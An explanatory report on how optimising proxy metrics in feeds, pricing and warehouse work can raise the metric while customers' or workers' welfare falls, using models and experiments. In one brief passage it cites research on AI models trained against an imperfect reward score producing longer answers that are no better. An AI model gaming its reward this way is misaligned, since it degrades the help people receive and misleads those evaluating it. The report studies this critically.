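# How metric-driven optimisation in shops, supply chains and recommendation systems affects customers and workers

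## What do these systems optimise, and whose welfare is at stake?

In metric-driven optimisation, software makes a very large number of small decisions by choosing whichever option is expected to most improve a chosen metric. Shops, streaming services, social networks, warehouses and delivery firms all use it. The decisions include which video comes next, what a carton of eggs costs this afternoon, how many parcels a worker should pick in an hour and who works on Saturday. The metrics include watch time, sales margin and units per hour. Each stands in for something harder to measure, such as whether viewers enjoy a service or whether a warehouse runs well, and each can rise while customers or workers become worse off.

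### The loop

Companies optimise shops, supply chains and recommendation systems in much the same way. A company picks a metric and builds a model that predicts how each option would affect it. The software then chooses the option with the best prediction. Next, the company runs an A/B test, an experiment in which it randomly gives users different versions of a product and compares the results. It keeps the version that does better on the metric and repeats the process.

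The most familiar case is the recommender system: software that chooses and orders the items a person sees, usually by predicting how that person will respond. The response in question is mostly engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, replies, watch time and session length. Suppose an invented feed scores every item like this:

score = 1 × (chance of a click) + 10 × (chance of a reply) + 0.2 × (expected minutes watched)

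For one reader and three items, the sums might come out as follows.

| Item | Chance of a click | Chance of a reply | Expected minutes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrel about a local election | 0.20 | 0.12 | 1.0 | 0.20 + 1.20 + 0.20 = 1.60 |
| Cooking video | 0.30 | 0.01 | 4.0 | 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.80 = 1.20 |
| A friend's photographs | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.10 = 1.00 |

The quarrel ranks first, although it is the item this reader is least likely to click on. If the company cuts the weight on replies from 10 to 2, the cooking video ranks first with 1.12, the photographs second with 0.68 and the quarrel last with 0.64. The order changes only because somebody at the company chose a different weight; the reader is the same. Neither version of the sum includes a term for whether the reader was glad to have seen the item.

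Real feeds use the same arithmetic with more terms. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, followed a post through the code that the social network X released in 2025. The system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, a model predicts 15 kinds of engagement for each one, and a weighted sum of those predictions gives the base score. X withheld the weights, so Bekavac and Mayer could see which behaviours the system predicted but not how each one affected the score. Newer source code supplied the weights in August 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, lists about 0.5 points for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a post's link. A reply was therefore worth about ten likes, down from 27 under the older published weights (13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like) that *Why Does Misinformation Propagate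 Faster?* (2026) uses in a simulation.

Changing how a recommender weights its predictions can also change whom it serves. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) describes an industrial recommender with one module that predicts watch time, likes and shares, and another that combines the predictions into a score. Its designers added a second recommender with the same structure for the people who post the items. In the second, they gave likes and comments more weight and watch time less, because creators can see likes and comments but cannot tell how long somebody watched.

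The same loop can guide decisions beyond feeds, such as pricing. An online grocer can try several prices for the same cereal, predict sales at each and keep the price with the highest margin. Dynamic pricing changes a price over time for all buyers as demand, stock or competitors' prices change. Surveillance pricing sets a person's price using their personal data. It is one form of personalisation, which means varying content, offers, prices or pay according to what a company knows about a person.

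Warehouse software usually optimises units per hour by adjusting the work rate, the number of items or tasks that managers expect a worker to complete in an hour. Scheduling software forecasts how many customers will come in and assigns shifts to match, typically to hold down labour cost as a share of sales. To lower its cost per completed delivery, a delivery platform can vary the pay it offers for a job and learn how little somebody will accept. All three systems affect workers, which matters for welfare because a worker who dislikes a work rate may have to find another job, while a viewer who dislikes a feed can close the app.

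### Why companies steer by proxies

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that a company uses in place of a goal that is hard to measure. For example, short-video services want to know what interests a viewer. *FlexRec* (2026) follows common practice in using the watch ratio as a proxy for interest. This is the time a person spent on a video divided by the video's length. The ratio is easy to collect because the app already records it. It is also clearly linked to revenue, because more viewing leaves more room for advertisements and gives subscribers more reason to stay.

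The third attraction is speed. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, each typically lasting three days to three months. The outcomes these companies care about most take longer to appear, so they extrapolate from short tests.

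Measuring the real goal would often not help, because measurements over a few weeks are mostly noise. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) compares 70 metrics from one platform's archive of experiments by their reliability, the share of the variation in measured effects that comes from true effects rather than chance. The platform's goal was profit, counted over the experiment and the four weeks after it. Profit was the least reliable of the 70, at 0.104, compared with a median of 0.759 for the candidate proxies, so a team that launched whatever seemed to raise profit would have been choosing mostly by chance.

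From the company's point of view, proxies work fairly well. The experts at the workshop thought it rare for a change to help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix tests in which the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95 percent of the time. The exceptions mostly involve changes to content quality, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing tests. *PROXIMA* (2026) adds that a proxy that tracks the long-run goal across all users may indicate the wrong direction for particular groups.

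This is not evidence about welfare, though, because the long-run outcome in these comparisons is a company goal. The workshop's standard example was the number of people who use a service on a given day six months later. A proxy can predict that number almost perfectly and still be a poor guide to whether those people are better off, since someone who keeps trying and failing to stop using an app counts as a retained user.

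How much this matters depends on optimisation pressure, which is how hard a system searches for the highest score on its metric, given how many options it tries and how finely it can adjust them. The best-scoring of three items in a feed is probably something the reader likes, but the best-scoring of several million, after years of adjustment, is more likely to owe its place to a quirk of the score. Formal models can be used to work out when that happens. The pressure is rising. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou in which AI agents propose changes to the recommender, write the code, run the A/B tests and judge the results. In three weeks, three automated workers turned 374 ideas into 10 changes fit to launch, and the time people spent in the app rose by 0.561 percent.

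Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes a tendency best known in the words of Strathern, who was writing about examinations in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*). Replies on X seem to be an example. A reply is decent evidence that a post started a conversation, until people who want reach begin writing posts to provoke replies. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's commentary on later releases of the code, X now labels posts that push people to reply, and a labelled post is meant to earn no points for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that X had switched the penalty on.

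The standard protection is a guardrail metric, a second measure that must not worsen while a company tries to raise the main one. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) gives an example from the audio service Spotify. A change is supposed to increase the minutes of music people play, and minutes of podcasts serve as the guardrail. The change passes only if the data rule out a drop in podcast listening larger than a margin fixed beforehand. Guardrails detect harm only in what somebody thought to measure, and in this example both metrics measure listening time. At Kuaishou, a change that moderately worsens a guardrail metric may still go ahead through an exception review if the gain is large enough.

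### Measuring how well off people are

Welfare means how well off a person is. Economists usually measure it for customers by consumer surplus, which is the most a buyer would have paid minus the price paid. A shopper who would pay up to $6 for a bag of coffee and gets it for $4 has a surplus of $2. If software raises that shopper's price to $5.50, the surplus shrinks to 50 cents and the shop's margin grows by $1.50. When a service is free, researchers can ask people how much money they would want in return for giving it up.

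Consumer surplus relies on revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, review reasons to doubt this inference. People give in to temptation, settle for the first tolerable option when they are tired, and keep up habits after better alternatives have appeared. In their example, a diner crosses town in heavy traffic to reach a highly rated restaurant, then wishes they had gone to the café nearby. The recommendation counts as a success in the data because the diner went. Uğurel and Yabe would have the system subtract the burden of the trip from the enjoyment of the meal and sometimes recommend nothing.

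Another approach is to ask people how they feel or what they want. Surveys of reported wellbeing cover happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression, and researchers usually express changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers differ. Surveys can also ask about stated preference, which is what people say they want. The most useful version is considered preference, the answer people give after they have had time to reflect and know what the choice involves. Somebody who watches videos until one in the morning may say at breakfast that an earlier night would have been better. These answers are also imperfect, because moods change for reasons unrelated to any app and people may describe the viewer they would like to be.

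The four things that matter most for workers are injury, pay, predictability and autonomy. Injury is the most concrete, and safety statistics usually count cases per hundred full-time workers a year. Hourly pay is overstated unless it counts unpaid waiting time and, for drivers, subtracts fuel and vehicle costs. Predictability covers how far ahead workers know their hours and how much their income varies from week to week. Autonomy, the hardest to measure, is whether a worker can slow down, take a break or turn down a task without a penalty. A change can improve one of these and worsen another. For example, a driver may earn more per hour but no longer know which hours will pay.

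Measures of customer welfare can disagree just as sharply. In the best-documented case, Facebook users wanted substantial payment to give up the site but felt slightly better without it. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, asked 2,844 American users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The median answer was $100 and the mean $180, which implies a consumer surplus of several hundred billion dollars a year across all American users. The researchers then paid a random subset of those who had asked for less than $102 to deactivate. This freed about an hour a day and improved their reported wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, roughly a quarter to two fifths of the effect of psychological treatments such as individual therapy.

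Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025) report two large experiments from before the 2020 election. Six weeks away from Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, and six weeks away from Instagram improved it by 0.041. These improvements are small but do not look like chance results.

Users may want payment to leave Facebook, even though leaving improves their mood, because they misjudge what it does for them. After a month away, those who had left asked for 13 percent less to stay away for another month. In the journal version of the study, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) conclude that traditional metrics may overstate consumer surplus. But a 13 percent drop leaves most of the valuation intact, and people may reasonably want things from Facebook other than a good mood, such as news, which those who left knew less about.

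People may also pay to avoid being the only one missing. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, reports experiments with college students on TikTok and Instagram. On the standard measure, which holds everyone else's use fixed, both platforms made students better off. Once the calculation included the harm that a popular platform does to those who stay off it, the welfare effect was negative, and large shares of active users preferred that the platform not exist. If so, the $100 is a real price, but part of it buys relief from a problem the platform itself creates. A claim that a service "raises welfare" is therefore nearly useless unless it specifies the measure.

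### What it takes to show harm

To show that optimisation has harmed people, the evidence must establish that the metric rose, that a named measure of welfare fell for the customers or workers concerned, and that the optimisation caused the fall, rather than a recession, a new rival or a change in who was using the service. Randomised experiments are the strongest evidence of cause, because chance alone decides who gets the optimised version. Comparisons with a similar group that the change did not affect are weaker, and simple correlations are much weaker still. Claims of benefit must meet the same standard, with welfare rising instead of falling. Kuaishou's extra app time, for example, shows that the metric rose, but not whether users' welfare changed or whether optimisation caused any such change.

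The Facebook experiments have a different limitation. Random assignment makes it credible that using Facebook lowered reported wellbeing a little. But the people who left gave up messages from friends and event invitations as well as the ranked feed, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of ranking posts by predicted engagement from the effect of having the service at all. To isolate the effect of ranking, an experiment would have to keep people on the platform and change only the order of what they see.

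## Why can a rising metric go with falling welfare?

The simplest reason a proxy can mislead is noise, which is fairly harmless by itself. Suppose a streaming service has 100 candidate programmes for one slot, and their true value to viewers follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The service sees only a proxy, which equals true value plus an independent error with the same standard deviation. It picks the programme with the highest proxy.

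The best of 100 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The proxy is the sum of true value and equally variable luck, so it varies √2 ≈ 1.41 times as much as true value, and the winner scores about 2.5 × 1.41 = 3.5. On average, half of that score is luck, so the winner is worth only about 1.8, while the best programme on the list is worth 2.5. The gap between the winner's score and its value grows with the number of candidates. With 10,000, the winner scores about 5.4 and is worth 2.7. Viewers still gain from the larger search, because 2.7 is more than the 1.8 they would get from 100 candidates and the average of 0 they would get from a programme picked at random.

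A change that wins an A/B test usually does less well after launch, a problem that companies running these tests call the winner's curse. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) traces it to using the same experiment both to choose a change and to estimate its effect. The overestimate grows with the noise in the test and with the threshold a change must meet, and it is worst when true effects are small. True effects are usually small in a mature product. *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that once a company has optimised its current version, most new versions tested against it probably have no effect. If 100 new versions all have no effect, the best of them will still seem to beat the current version by about 2.5 standard errors (the unit of chance variation in a test), so the company reports a gain although its users notice no difference.

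How much harm noise in a metric does depends on how the errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that when errors follow a bell curve, the link between proxy and goal weakens only very slowly as selection gets stricter. When errors follow a power law, extreme values are still rare but far more common than on a bell curve. The highest scores may then come mostly from extreme errors, so stricter selection can lower the true value of what a company picks. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for such cases that even if proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match, choosing only from the top 14 percent may be counterproductive.

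As long as the error is independent of true value, though, choosing by the proxy cannot do worse on average than choosing at random, because a higher true value can only help an option to win. Such error can remove the benefit of searching, but error can leave people worse off than no search only if it is larger for options that are worth less. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, construct a case in which the options with the lowest true value tend to have the largest errors. As the proxy score required for selection rises, the average true value of the selected options falls towards the lowest possible. Headlines may work a little like this, since there are no facts to limit the headline of an article with nothing to report. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for somebody to measure how often real metrics behave this way.

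### Four Goodhart effects

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways in which a metric can diverge from a goal. The noise example illustrates what they call the regressional effect, in which selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. They consider this effect unavoidable, but in their simple model, as in the streaming example, stricter selection still raises the expected value of the goal.

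The extremal effect occurs when optimisation pushes a metric outside the range in which it was informative. Among people who watch for between ten minutes and an hour a night, more minutes may well mean more enjoyment. A service that then gets viewers to watch for four hours has no evidence that they enjoy the extra hours, which may harm them by cutting into their sleep.

In the causal effect, a company raises the metric in a way that doesn't advance the goal. A grocer might notice that loyal customers open its app often and start sending everybody notifications. App openings rise but loyalty doesn't, so the effort is mostly wasted. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of what happens when AI models are trained heavily to maximise an imperfect score, predicts that the causal effect will look much like the regressional one. Its example is a score that favours long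 answers because informative answers tend to be long; optimising that score produces longer answers that are no better. The causal effect harms people when the intervention has bad side effects, as when notifications distract somebody trying to concentrate.

The adversarial effect arises when other people respond to the metric in pursuit of their own goals. For example, some users of X write posts to fish for replies. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Because these people may want something quite different from what the metric's designer wanted, their responses can leave everybody else worse off than if there had been no metric.

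*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to the first version of Garrabrant's classification, objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be much use and that the regressional effect does not seem to be what Goodhart's law was about. The first objection matters for shops and warehouses because a seller who buys fake reviews and a worker who skips a safety check to hit a target are both responding to a metric, but they need very different treatment.

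A bigger limitation for questions about welfare is that Manheim and Garrabrant define the goal as whatever the optimiser intends. If a company's goal is profit, its metric can track profit perfectly, with no Goodhart effect of any kind, while its customers become worse off. Working out who loses, and how much, requires a model that includes customers or workers.

### Viewers who watch more than they want

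Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built such a model for feeds. In it, the platform's operators want to make users happy and treat a long session as a sign of success. The paper compares them to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest was hoping someone would move the bowl.

The user in the model has two selves. The reflective self enjoys the content until it has had enough. After each item, it would still gain from the next one with probability q, and each item it wants is worth v on average. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. With probability p, an item hooks it, and the user moves on to the next item without stopping to decide. The reflective self can end the session only when the impulsive self is not hooked. Each item also takes up time, which is worth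 1 per item in the model.

A session then has two stretches. The first lasts as long as the reflective self is still gaining, which is 1/(1 − q) items on average. The second contains the items the user watches only because of the impulsive self, p/(1 − p) of them on average. So:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net utility = v/(1 − q) − expected session length

Net utility is what the reflective self gets from a visit minus the value of the time spent. If it would be negative, the user does not visit. The results below use v = 2.

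| Feed | p | q | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.5 | 0.875 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Harder still to put down | 0.9 | 0.8 | 5 | 9 | 14, so the user quits | −4 if the user stayed |

An A/B test on average session length would show the same improvement for the second and third feeds, from 6 items to 9, even though one cuts the user's benefit by three quarters and the other nearly doubles it.

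If a company keeps raising p and changes nothing else, its metric improves until p reaches 5/6, where sessions average 10 items and the user's net utility is zero. If p rises further, the user goes "cold turkey", as Kleinberg and colleagues put it, and session length drops to zero. The value of p that maximises session length therefore leaves the user with no net benefit. The company gets no warning from retention figures, because the user keeps coming back until p exceeds 5/6.

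The company could tell the two 9-item feeds apart with a short survey asking people after each session how worthwhile it was. In the feed that is harder to put down, the average answer is the same after 3 items as after 30, because an extra item is as likely to be unwanted as wanted and the gains and losses cancel. In the feed that stays interesting for longer, the average answer climbs from about 1.7 after 3 items to about 27 after 30. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest counting how many people visit. If fewer people visit but those who do stay longer, the feed has probably become harder to put down without becoming better.

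Things that are hard to put down are often good. Kleinberg and colleagues consider feeds in which an item's value, v, rises with its impulsive pull, p. If v = 2 + p and q stays at 0.8, net utility climbs from 5 when p is 0 to about 6.5 when p is 0.55, and then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9. Session length rises all the way, so it is a good guide to welfare at first and a bad one later. It stays a good guide throughout if nothing in the feed is very hard to put down and all items are worth about the same.

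The most contestable assumption is that the reflective self is the real one. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat its preferences as the person's actual preferences. But somebody who resolves to watch only documentaries and then spends the evening laughing at comedy clips may simply have made a silly resolution. The model can accommodate this doubt by counting the pleasure of impulsive watching. Going from p = 0.5 to p = 0.8 adds three items that the reflective self does not want. If each gives pleasure worth u, the loss is 3 × (1 − u), which disappears only when u reaches 1, meaning that watching is as good as whatever else the person would have done. So even if impulsive pleasure counts, the extra watching is harmful when that pleasure is worth less than the sleep or conversation it replaced. People's later regrets, or their willingness to switch on a time limit, are some evidence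 about whether it was worth less.

In the model, longer sessions can go with lower utility even without an impulsive self (p = 0). A feed with v = 2 and q = 0.8 gives sessions of 5 items and a net utility of 5. Suppose padding the feed lowers the value of each item to 1.4 but makes the user need more of them, so that q rises to 0.9. Sessions then double to 10 items and net utility falls to 4. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a viewer who deliberately chooses every video in a long instructional series, but is still worse off than with a single short video that would have been enough.

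The model understates the harm platforms can do, because it assumes that people correctly forecast the value of a visit and stay away when it is negative. Under that assumption, the worst a platform can do is leave people no better off than if it did not exist. People who misjudge their own use can end up worse off than that, which may partly explain why Facebook users felt slightly better after a few weeks away. Kleinberg and colleagues also leave out habit. If a month of heavy use makes a feed harder to stop using, the harm from raising p would build up after the A/B test has finished.

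### Workers who drop what nobody measures

Economists had a similar model for employment decades earlier. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why so many jobs pay a fixed wage when the employer could pay for measured results. They argued that most jobs involve several tasks, and that rewarding one draws effort away from the others. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and teaching writing. Factory workers on piece rates may let quality slip or mistreat the machines.

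An invented warehouse picker shows how it works. The picker divides effort between speed (s), which a scanner records, and care (c), which nobody records. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of b for each unit of speed. On top of the fixed wage, the picker's payoff is:

b × s + 1.5 × (s + c) − ½s² − ½c² − ½sc

The second term is the satisfaction the picker gets from doing both tasks properly. The squared terms are the strain of each task, and the last term makes care more tiring the faster the picker goes. The picker does best by choosing s = 1 + b/0.75 and c = 1 − b/1.5. With no bonus, speed and care are both 1. A bonus of 0.75 doubles speed to 2 and halves care to 0.5. A bonus of 1.5 raises speed to 3 and reduces care to 0. The picker is as hard-working and conscientious as before, and total effort has gone up.

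Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the bonus that an employer should pay in such a case. They take the value of extra speed, subtract the value of the care it displaces, and reduce the result to allow for risk, because workers dislike pay that depends on an unreliable measurement. Here each unit of speed displaces half a unit of care, so if a unit of care is worth twice as much to the employer as a unit of speed, the right bonus is zero. Better scanners would reduce the risk in the picker's pay, but the right bonus would stay at zero as long as care goes unmeasured, because extra speed would still displace care.

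Holmstrom and Milgrom's starkest result concerns a job that is worthless without a task that can't be measured. If the worker can move effort freely between tasks, any bonus for the measured task draws all the effort there. A fixed wage is then best, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that this helps explain why piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing, and why factories that use them often monitor quality closely.

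This argument assumes that speed and care compete for workers' effort. Sometimes they don't: a tidy workstation makes a picker both faster and safer. If most care is like that, a bonus for speed will increase care as well. The argument also assumes that workers take some care without being paid for it, since otherwise there would be none to lose. Most people who have had a job would probably accept that assumption.

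For a question about welfare, a more serious gap in this model is that the employer bears the loss. A picker who chooses to work faster for a bonus does so because it leaves them better off. With the fixed wage unchanged, their payoff rises from 1.5 without a bonus to 4.5 with the large one. Suppose the manager offers no bonus and instead threatens to dismiss anyone whose speed falls below 3. The picker works at the same pace and with as little care as under the large bonus, so units per hour are the same, but the payoff drops to zero. A picker with a good alternative would leave, so the threat works only where other jobs are scarce or worse.

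Workers can also end up worse off under a bonus if they give up care that was protecting their own backs and underestimate the risk. It takes evidence from warehouses to determine whether real speed targets resemble the bonus or the threat, and how they affect injuries.

### Objectives that leave something out

An objective can leave out something people value, such as care in the warehouse. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes choosing a goal for AI software as closely related to the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom studied, with the software in place of the worker. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general theorem about such omissions.

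In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of each is better. The attributes share a limited resource, such as users' attention, so one can grow indefinitely only at the expense of others. The system's objective includes only some of these attributes. Whenever an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the system can raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resource to increase one that is included. So if the system settles, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum.

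That need not be a disaster, but it becomes one under the two conditions that the stronger theorem adds. First, going too far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, so that no amount of one good thing can make up for an unlimited loss of another. (Mathematically, the set of achievable states above any given level of utility must be closed and bounded.) Second, at least one ignored attribute must be able to fall far enough. A system that pursues the same incomplete objective for long enough will then push the person's utility below any given level, however low. This holds whichever attributes the objective includes and however cleverly the system optimises.

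Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem with a feed that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder and more expensive to measure, and wellbeing is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. Suppose the feed starts out diverse and pleasant but earns little, and the system steadily shifts attention towards the two attributes in the objective.

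| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Wellbeing | Objective | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Balance | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Between the start and the balance, the objective and total utility rise together, so the objective is a good proxy over that range. After that, the objective gains another 41 percent while total utility falls by 29 percent. The trade-off is worst in the last step, where the objective rises by about 0.1 and total utility drops by nearly 2.

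The example also shows that the theorem depends heavily on how far the omitted qualities can fall. Here diversity and wellbeing cannot go below zero, so the feed ends up only a little worse than it began. Some qualities that real businesses leave out of their metrics also have a floor. For example, a feed cannot become less varied than one that shows the same thing over and over. Health and sleep can fall much further, and beyond some point no quantity of cheap groceries or good television would make up for losing them.

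The assumption that fits companies least well is that nobody ever changes the objective. Customers complain, staff resign, newspapers investigate and managers adjust the weights. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that utility keeps rising if the system makes efficient trades, people point it at the attributes they care most about at each review, and it does not move too far between reviews. Holding the ignored attributes constant also works, if somebody can manage it. The pace of optimisation therefore also matters. AI agents that speed up changes to a feed, as at Kuaishou, leave less time for anybody to notice what the objective has left out.

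### Three causes that need different cures

The theorem assumes the system is supposed to serve one person's wishes. A company has customers, workers and shareholders, and it may leave something out of its objective on purpose. When a metric rises and somebody's welfare falls, there are three possible causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

The company may misunderstand its users. It believes that long sessions mean happy people, and it would change course if it learned otherwise. Kleinberg and colleagues isolate this case by giving the platform in their model no profit motive. The company could correct its mistake by running satisfaction surveys, showing break reminders to see how many people leave when prompted, or asking users how long they had meant to stay.

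Alternatively, the company may understand its users well and profit from the harm. When a grocer raises the price of coffee for a shopper who will still buy it, the grocer gains what the shopper loses. Better information makes this worse, because the grocer can judge more exactly how much the shopper will pay. Anything that makes the harmful option less profitable helps, such as a rival shop, easy price comparison or a legal limit.

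A feed can raise its metric with or without harming users. If a platform earns one cent per item, both of the 9-item feeds in the table earn it 9 cents a session, so it has no financial reason to prefer the harmful one. Profit and welfare conflict when the harmless option costs more. For example, good programmes are expensive to make, while playing the next video automatically costs almost nothing.

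Finally, the harm may fall on people whom the metric does not count. A company that promises faster delivery can raise customer satisfaction without misjudging what customers want or deceiving them, while putting more strain on pickers and drivers. Surveying customers, however carefully, will not reveal that strain. The students caught in the TikTok and Instagram trap are in a similar position, and a time limit on one phone would not free them. The remedy is to include the people left out, either by measuring what happens to them or by giving them some power over the decision through safety law, a union contract or an agreement among users.

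The cause can also change within a single case. A company may start with an honest mistake about its users, then discover the harm through a survey and find that fixing it would cost a tenth of its revenue. If it carries on, the problem is no longer that it misunderstands its users, so another survey will not help.

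## Does ranking by engagement serve viewers and readers?

Ranking by engagement gets people to use a service more, but there is much less evidence that it shows them things they are glad to see. Twitter is the best-studied case. In the company's internal A/B tests, people spent more time on the platform with its engagement-ranked feed than with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from the accounts they follow. Under the logic of revealed preference, the extra time would mean that people preferred the engagement-ranked feed. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this inference by asking users.

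### What Twitter's ranking selected

In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X) through an online work platform. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts in their engagement-ranked feed, hiding the posts while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from the accounts each participant followed. They then showed the participant both sets, mixed in random order.

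For each post, participants reported which emotions the author expressed, which emotions they felt, and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. If the post was political, they also judged how partisan it was, whether it attacked the other side, and how it made them feel about each side. The table gives the main differences, measured in standard deviations. A positive number means the engagement-ranked posts scored higher.

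| Outcome | All posts | Political posts only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see posts like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

In the ranked feed, 62 percent of political posts expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the chronological feed, and 46 percent attacked the other side, compared with 38 percent. Posts in the ranked feed were also more partisan, by 0.24 standard deviations. They left readers feeling a little worse about their political opponents (0.17) and very slightly better about their own side (0.08).

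Readers felt more of every emotion in the survey, including happiness, which rose by 0.12. Milli and colleagues had predicted more happiness but less anger, anxiety and sadness, because they reasoned that a company that tests its ranking for retention would end up choosing posts that make people feel good. This was the only one of their five main predictions that the data didn't support. That matters because people often defend engagement metrics with the same reasoning, arguing that users won't keep returning to something that upsets them.

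The last row of the table is the most important for welfare. Across all posts, people wanted the engagement-ranked ones only slightly more than the newest ones. Among political posts, they wanted the engagement-ranked ones less than the newest ones. Since the overall figure is positive, engagement ranking presumably did better than chronological order with everything else, such as jokes, sport and news from friends. The audit therefore shows that engagement ranking fails readers on politics, where people respond a lot to posts they would rather not have seen, but not that it fails them in general.

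People's decisions to follow angry accounts largely fail to explain why Twitter's ranked feed was angrier than the chronological one, because both feeds draw on those decisions. Users' answers about what they wanted to see also suggest that the ranking wasn't just finding angry posts they liked, at least for politics, though people may be reluctant to admit that they enjoy angry posts.

Milli and colleagues then ranked posts by stated preference. They scored each of about twenty posts per person as 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more, and kept the ten with the highest scores. The resulting feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile posts than the engagement-ranked feed.

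The drawback is that nearly all of the reduction came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents and posts that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and readers felt no more warmly towards their opponents than under engagement ranking. People got a more pleasant feed partly by hearing less from those who disagree with them. That may well suit the reader, but it could be bad for everybody else if it makes politics more hostile.

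The pool held only twenty posts, and engagement ranking had picked about half of them. A platform with thousands of posts to choose from might find civil ones from opponents that people would be glad to read. Even within the twenty, Milli and colleagues found that breaking ties in favour of posts without hostility greatly reduced hostile content without making the feed more one-sided.

The study's participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. 53 percent were under 35, compared with 33 percent in the survey. They also answered questions about every post, whereas people normally scroll past most of them. The exact effect sizes may therefore not hold for all users.

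### Values, and the trouble with replies

Whether people want to see a post is a fairly narrow test of whether a feed serves them. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people's feeds reflect what they care about in life. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 active American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and partisanship. Participants completed a standard psychological survey covering 19 values, such as tolerance, dominance and hedonism.

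A browser extension collected two X feeds from each person. "Following" contains posts from accounts the person has chosen, and X's algorithm selects the posts in "For You". The researchers explain in Fast Company Middle East that they used a tool based on standard psychological classifications to measure the values expressed in posts, so that they could compare these with each person's own values.

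Posts from the accounts people followed reflected their values. However, Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* reports that the algorithm was more likely to put a post in the For You feed if it conflicted with a user's values than if it matched them.

Replies are the likely reason. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), it was mainly when people replied that their behaviour departed from their values. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of interactions, but the algorithm seems to learn more from them than from commoner responses. The older published weights suggest how lopsided this could be. They made one reply worth 27 likes, so if every other interaction had been a like, that 6.8 percent would have carried about two thirds of the total weight. (This is only a rough guide, because X applies the weights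 to predictions rather than to past behaviour.)

The pattern was stronger among Democrats. Epstein told 404 Media that the cause is unclear, and that X may carry more right-wing content or Democrats may be quicker to argue with posts they dislike.

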